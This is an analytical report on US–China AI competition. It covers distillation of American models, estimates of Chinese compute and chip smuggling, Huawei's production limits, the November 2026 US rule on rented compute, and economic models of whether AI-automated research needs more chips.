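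Compute constrains even a laboratory that is content to follow, though distillation lowers the amount it needs. That reduction happens once, while the leader's compute keeps growing. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and the follower's stays the same, the follower uses up a threefold saving in about 14 months. After that it falls behind again, even if it copies as skilfully as before. To keep a constant distance, a follower must expand its stock of chips at the same rate as the leader, though from a smaller base.

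Laboratories that copy the leaders don't have to stay behind permanently. Ho thinks only better methods of its own would give a laboratory with less compute a chance to overtake, but catching up with little compute makes that easier. A distilled model can also surpass the model it learned from. Lambert points to a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. But Anthropic had plenty of compute for the rest of the training, and a Chinese laboratory might not.

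### If the teachers are withheld

Distillation depends on the leader selling access to its models. If an American company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, nobody outside can distil it until then. If the company's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it more than triples in those six months. The delay would matter most if the leader were using that model to develop the next one, as advocates of denial expect near AGI.

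A company that withholds a model also loses the revenue from it, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access to developers. Followers also have alternatives. Lambert finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller, openly available one may work better. Beren notes that Chinese experts could write the training examples instead, though more slowly and at greater cost. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation permanently would cause only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies that have their own data. The loss would be greatest in fields where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, because a first set of good answers is hardest to get elsewhere in those fields.

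Blocking suspicious customers while selling to everyone else is cheaper for the companies, but some distillers still get through. In June Osmonbekov (2026) noted that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, which left the job of stopping it largely to the providers. Anthropic reported that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The three US agencies suggest secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but customers wrongly suspected would then unknowingly get worse answers.

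A provider that blocks distillers may send them to a competitor. By December 2026 Chinese developers were turning to Google's Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. A block would show how much Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models only if it covered every strong model on the market. Even then, its effect would be hard to separate from that of chip restrictions, which Washington tightened in the same months, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes.

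## Whether a shortage of chips is holding Chinese labs back

Chinese labs get computing power from legally imported chips, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rented data centres abroad. Nobody publishes a full count of any of these, so every total is an estimate, but the estimates are good enough to show that China has far fewer chips than the United States. It is harder to show how much this slows Chinese developers. The best test so far is the November 2026 US rule restricting rentals.

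### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This sevenfold gap is somewhat larger than the fivefold gap in the AI Futures Project's figures. Epoch used customs records, which are least reliable for smuggled goods. It also assigns chips to the country where they are located, so a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company doesn't count as Chinese.

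Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China, and roughly equals what one American lab, xAI, had at the time.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch then assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the share could be from 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number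 of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, each with a wide range.

Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Part of any mismatch is harmless, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, the price of an AI server.

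Nanos and colleagues estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. This is within Epoch's range, although the 1.5-gigawatt estimate includes part of 2026. Their company, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the estimate, and outsiders can check only the public part. Purchases in public records are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year.

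Buyers of smuggled chips can pay up to about twice the manufacturer's price. A company would be unlikely to pay that much if it could get enough chips in other ways, so the premium is good evidence that some Chinese buyers are short of chips and not just of money. At least the smaller developers are short of money too. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

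Rented compute is the hardest to count. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it at all. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. It also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, of about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. IFP made this projection before the new rule.

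| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, to end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | Follows from Epoch's statement that the alleged smuggling equals a quarter of it |
| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | At most 6% of Nvidia's output, against a central estimate of just under 4% |
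| Rented abroad, end of 2026 | about 1 million | A projection, with no published data from providers |

The first three rows add up to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents inside China at the end of 2026. This total leaves out imports and smuggling during 2026, and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. If Chinese companies rented a million more abroad, they would be renting 27% of their compute, close to Wang's estimate.

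### What limits Huawei's production

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's worldwide output in 2026 to equal only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, each with about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100 on average, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, each with almost four times.

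These figures probably understate the real gap, because Huawei's software is less mature and uses less of each chip's rated speed. But Nvidia sells worldwide, so the ratio between the two companies doesn't measure the gap between their countries.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. A model has to read its active parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so a processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory, which is adequate for processing a prompt but less suitable for generating the answer. The remaining 510,000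 depend on the stockpile or on smuggled memory.

Chipmaking tools are the other limit. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC will for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei could compensate by using larger dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

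share = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die. With an assumed D of 0.2, 45% of dies of 4 square centimetres would be free of defects, but only 26% of dies of 6.65. Huawei's main chip of 2025 had dies of about the larger size, and its 2026 chips have dies of about the smaller one. Epoch thinks Huawei made them smaller to get more working dies.

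Chinese memory production is growing quickly from a very low base. Epoch uses forecasts that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei that year, down from 73 times in 2026, but Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times.

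The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out the ordinary and smuggled memory that Huawei relies on in 2026. But even with an implausible amount of smuggled memory, ten times what Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Training is harder on Huawei's chips than running a finished model. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia's chips after failing to complete a run. A large training run also needs its chips close together. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

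### Seven months behind or almost level

Despite having so few chips, Chinese labs have produced models that trail American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Yet Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

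Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%, or about 40 points. The percentage has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If every model had 1,000 points more, the same lead would be 1.6%. The difference in points does mean something. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points corresponds to winning this share of comparisons:

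share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 40-point gap, voters would prefer the Chinese model's answers in 44% of comparisons. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes on them depend on style. Epoch's index includes many tasks that are too hard for weaker models, so it shows differences that casual users would rarely notice.

Converting the points into months resolves much of the disagreement. OpenAI's o1 led in February 2025 with about 1,406 points. The top American score rose about 97 points over the next 13 months, or 7.5 a month, so a 40-point gap amounts to about five months. This estimate is rough because scores on such a leaderboard can drift over time. Stanford's figures also show that the gap had grown by March 2026, since DeepSeek's R1 trailed o1 by only 0.4%, or about six points, in February 2025.

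The scores behind Epoch AI's average show something similar. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, while the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145, with a margin from 140 to 153. OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher than Qwen3-Max in April, so China was at least eight months behind if the central estimates are right.

Estimates of the lag in 2026 vary with the models they include. Epoch estimates that open-weight models, not all of them Chinese, have been four months behind since January, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. These estimates cover only released models. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, the lag between the labs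 is longer than the estimates suggest.

### What a seven-month lag implies

The lag formula calculates a yearly growth rate from a gap in compute and a lag in time, so the result depends on which gap one uses. If Chinese companies rent 30% of their compute abroad, they can use about 14% of the world total rather than 10%, which shrinks the gap with the United States from sevenfold to fivefold. The gap between laboratories is wider. As reported earlier, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

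| Gap in compute | Yearly growth that would explain a seven-month lag | Help from copying needed if growth is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5× (compute that companies can use) | 16× | 1.3× |
| 7× (compute inside each country) | 28× | 1.8× |
| 10× (leading laboratories) | 52× | 2.6× |

Effective compute is unlikely to grow 52-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Mertens and colleagues found a 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for typical models. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of about ninefold a year.

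Copying is the more likely explanation, because the several-fold saving Ho estimates is enough to provide even the 2.6-fold help that a tenfold gap requires. Chinese labs could therefore have a serious shortage of chips despite the short lag, though the lag doesn't prove that they do.

### The rule on rented compute

Chinese companies were long able to rent chips in third countries when they were not allowed to import them. BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, which raised questions about Nvidia's compliance with export rules. Huang resigned as chief executive, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

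The rule controls chips and not the rental contract, so suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. BIS measures compute in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100's total is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million for one data centre or for several that work as a unit. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

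A laboratory just below the limit, with 750 H800s, could repeat the whole training of V3 in about five months if its chips ran at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Pretraining a model of Kimi K3's estimated size would take 15 to 30 months, which is too slow to compete. The laboratory could therefore run experiments and serve a modest number of customers, but its data centre would need a licence for large training runs.

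Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

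If Chinese companies lost all their overseas compute, and that was 30% of their total, the lag formula gives a delay of about two months at tenfold growth. A company that rents half its compute overseas would fall behind by nearly four months. The loss would grow over time if overseas capacity would otherwise have risen to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that IFP projected for the end of 2027, which is three times Huawei's output for 2026.

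### Effects reported so far

The reports about Z.ai and Moonshot come mostly from anonymous insiders. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, says Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but it expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of K3.

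The rule is hard to blame for the missed November date, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing services another 90 days. One of the insiders attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which was in the same position, began to distil models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. So the one delay that had already happened is better evidence that distillation matters than that chips do.

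Moonshot's forecast is more directly about compute. If a new model takes a fixed amount of computing, doubling the interval between releases suggests that the company gets about half its compute from abroad. If each release came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months rather than double, because each model would have to last six months longer. But Moonshot has reasons to sound pessimistic, since dire forecasts may help it get scarce chips at home or lenient treatment abroad.

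Larger companies have spoken on the record, but they too were describing future effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop, and that it "sets everyone back in China". A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. Kok and colleagues report both statements. Investors would punish false claims, but executives may also like having an outside cause to blame for a late model or lower spending.

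The actions of suppliers and lenders are better evidence than forecasts. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-east Asia, and some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. The Business Times also cites an index on which the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 fell 7% after the end of October, to $7.19, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. These events show that the rule has alarmed lenders, server suppliers and data-centre operators, but they don't yet show that it has made any model worse or delayed its release.

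A shortage of chips and a loss of access to distillation should have different effects in 2027. Fewer chips would make pretraining runs smaller or slower and raise the price of renting chips inside China. Better safeguards against distillation would mostly weaken the later stages of training, without affecting rental prices. The two should also hurt different companies. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with a chip shortage because they invested early in data centres at home, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals. If the start-ups fell behind the large companies while both kept access to the same teacher models, a lack of chips would be the likely cause.

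Some effects of the shortage should come even later. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, says existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain current operations for six to 12 months. He expects companies to have more difficulty when they need larger clusters to train their next flagship models. Global Times is a state newspaper that usually stresses China's resilience, so his admission of a weakness there deserves some weight.

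### Whether denial makes China self-reliant

Critics argue that denying China chips speeds up the development of its own chip industry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) quotes experts who said that the tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Demand has moved to Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Large orders give Huawei money for research, and customers who adapt their software to its chips help it find and fix problems.

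Beijing has refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. IFP noted that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, apparently to promote Chinese alternatives. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval would alone add about a fifth to the compute inside China and, at tenfold annual growth, cut the lag by about a month.

Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that it considers a strong chip industry worth some delay in AI. The companies that wanted the chips did not make the decision, so the refusal doesn't show that the laboratories have enough. Part of the shortage is therefore China's choice, so removing the American controls would not end the shortage.

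China also has more electricity to spare than the United States, where power may become the main limit, as Rostoum argued for CEPA. Cheap, plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, and Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and it planned to ship a system with 8,192 in late 2026. But spare electricity becomes an advantage only once China can make or buy many more chips. Even if Huawei's chips needed twice as much power as an H100 for the same computing, its whole 2026 output would draw only about 2.5 gigawatts.

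Forecasts of when that will be differ widely. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China's AI processors will be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028 and its advanced memory in 2028. It cites revenue from Huawei's AI chips, which by its count rose almost 14-fold between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. But revenue is a better measure of demand in a protected market than of how much computing the chips can do. Futurum's forecast is also about independence, while Epoch's is about quantity, so both could be right. By 2028, China could be making AI chips without foreign parts but producing only a small percentage of the computing power that Nvidia does.

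Production estimates are the main reply to the critics. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because Chinese chips cost more to make at scale and have unreliable software. Buyers also can't easily switch to Chinese suppliers, since SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and DeepSeek and others faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

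Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's soonest for running finished models, which depends more on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. At assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's best chip of 2026 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Every Huawei chip that serves customers can free an Nvidia chip for training, so Chinese production helps labs even before they can train models on Chinese chips.

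Until about 2028, those who favor denying China chips are probably right that it can't make up the loss at home, and a lasting cut in imports and rented compute should slow its largest training runs. The critics' case grows stronger around 2030. Epoch calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least six times all the compute in China at the end of 2025 but less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Huawei's production would be enough for China to build AGI if that takes a few million chips, but the United States would keep its advantage into the 2030s if the outcome depends on who has more.

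## Whether AI that does AI research still needs more compute

People have done most AI research so far, and a state that is short of chips can't easily hire ten times as many experts. Near AGI that could change, since a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of an AI program. If these AI researchers find better algorithms without more experiments, a state with fewer chips could still advance quickly, and chip denial would fail just when its supporters expect it to matter most. But if they must test most ideas on many chips, the extra researchers will mostly wait for results.

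### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function:

R = [θC^ρ + (1 − θ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research output, C is research compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three are expressed as multiples of their present levels, so each equals 1 today. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how important compute is at present. If C rises by 1%, R rises by about θ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is σ rewritten to suit the formula. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes R = C^θ × L^(1−θ).

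Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays the same, and θ = 0.5. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

R = 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10) ≈ 1.8

The table gives the result for other values of σ, and also the position of a rival with a tenth of the leader's research compute.

| σ | Output with 10× labour, same compute | Output with a tenth of the compute, same labour | Labour that makes up for having a tenth of the compute |
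|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1× | 0.1× | no amount |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 0.18× | no amount |
| 1 | 3.2× | 0.32× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 0.43× | 2.8× |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output no matter how much labour is added. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour would only double output, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could never exceed a fifth of the leader's present output. Above σ = 1 there is no such limit, and at σ = 2 the rival could match the leader's present output with less than three times the leader's labour.

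The results also depend on θ, the weight on compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If each input's share of spending reflects its importance, θ is nearer two-thirds. Ten times the labour then yields 1.4 times the output at σ = 0.5, 2.2 times at σ = 1 and 3.0 times at σ = 2.

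### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. In that case

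ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of compute. If labour becomes dearer relative to compute and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to exchange and σ is high.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in the relative price of labour leads companies to use about 28% more compute per employee. If the production function gives compute and labour equal weight (θ = 0.5), a company with a tenth of a rival's research compute could match the rival's research output with about 2.5 times the labour.

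Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the models they want to improve, so that each experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow. The relevant input becomes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. With this input, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

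The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the input is operations, they bought more of it as it got cheaper, as one expects when inputs can replace each other. If the input is experiments, they kept buying them even though their price rose faster than the price of labour, which suggests that they had no substitute.

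In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates itself while the stock of chips stays fixed, is almost impossible. It would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers alone could have caused one. Better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

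The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is very different, with about 90% of research and development compute going to work other than final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be off, and the second one badly, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The second equation fits the data almost perfectly, but this is weak support because the same figure for training compute appears on both sides.

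The first estimate of σ is fragile too. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Output has a ceiling again because σ is below 1, but with θ = 0.5 that ceiling is more than 300 times present output. A σ slightly below 1 would therefore hardly limit the output of a laboratory with plenty of AI researchers, whereas a σ near zero would stop its output from growing at once.

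Under the second version, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute that trains models a tenth of the size can run as many experiments near its own scale as the leader can near the frontier. A compute shortage caused by chip denial would then not slow the follower's research on models of that size, unless it needed experiments at the leader's scale to catch up.

### What researchers can find with small experiments

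*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the compute used for the experiments in the original papers behind 36 pretraining improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements would still have been possible if no researcher could use more than eight H100s, and about half if total operations had been capped at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

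Some important inventions took little compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day at 40% of its rated speed. Nine of the 36 inventions used a negligible number of operations because they only make the same calculation run faster, so nobody had to train a full model to test them. Such inventions can still take a lot of hardware: ZeRO, which divides a model's data among many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

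These figures include only the published experiments, so they leave out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. They also don't cover reinforcement learning or inventions that companies keep secret. On the other hand, the researchers had fairly plentiful compute. With less, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier or let their chips run for longer. Barnett's study therefore shows that many good ideas took little compute to demonstrate once someone had them, but not how much compute a laboratory needs to find the next one.

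Experiments have also used more compute over time. Among inventions that took a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. That was slower than the growth in compute used to train frontier models, which rose four- to fivefold a year over a similar period. This suggests an answer somewhere between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, although researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it.

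If the trend continues, a typical invention in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. Such a cluster would need about a month at the speed DeepSeek got from its chips. China as a whole has enough chips for many projects of this size, but a start-up that must also train its next model and serve customers could run only a few.

The main objection is that small experiments can miss gains that appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

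capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms increase capability until A also reaches 10, at which point capability is 100. After that, even a brilliant AI doing the research can't increase capability further until the laboratory gets more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it was already visible in small experiments. The serious risk is a method that looks useless in a small run and helps only in a large one. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because laboratories have little reason to test an idea in a large run after it has failed in a small one.

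Researchers may also have found methods that favour large runs because their employers wanted to improve large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips is a modest example of research prompted by a shortage. But such research would have to keep producing gains for years to replace growth in compute, and no frontier laboratory has tried to advance that way.

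### Whether progress can speed up on fixed chips

Three papers from autumn 2026 address whether AI could sustain its own progress without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more research effort should improve algorithms by about 15%, enough for the next point. If a point raises research productivity by less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

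Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point a model gains now raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025 when its engineers estimated, in a survey, that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point compounds to about that much over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, so the true figure would be lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points probably add more than the first ones did. The calculation suggests that AI progress still depended on growing inputs in mid-2026, but it doesn't show how long that will last.

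*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do 90% of research tasks instead of half, but efficiency stays the same, those 10,000 have to cover nearly twice as many kinds of task, leaving less compute for each on average.

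If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that only people can do will limit research output. Tadepalli's baseline σ, which here measures how well one research task can replace another, is 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output at most about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. The human bottleneck therefore eases quickly as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks, and the supply of AI labour becomes the more likely limit.

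For that supply to sustain an acceleration on fixed chips, efficiency must at least double whenever research input doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which barely meets this condition. An intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter of the two limits in 80% of the simulations, and knowing more about its growth would reduce the uncertainty more than knowing everything else in the model.

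By design, the model excludes the compute used for experiments and training. It is meant to test whether AI labour could grow fast enough on a fixed supply of chips, and it assumes that this labour would have enough chips to test its ideas. If experiments are hard to replace, some of the simulated explosions would die out.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider evidence. Its lead author is Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, and his co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper cites estimates for three fields of AI research in which each doubling of research effort yielded between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. If AI did all the research, these returns held and there were no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

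Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They point out that the estimated returns come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from chips. If so, returns would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates could instead be too low if a better AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, or if AI learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, as developers already do with scaling laws.

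The papers are not fully independent, because they reuse many of the same estimates and Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. All of them allow for an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of chips, but none has data showing that the need to run experiments would not hold it back.

### AI that needs fewer experiments

A good researcher saves compute by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code in every run so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

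Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia, and compared AIs with the best human attempt on each task. The experts used the same coding AI but no other AI. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI reached it in 20, the AI had a compute multiplier of two.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled only about every 15 months across both periods. AI is thus improving much faster at reaching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it.

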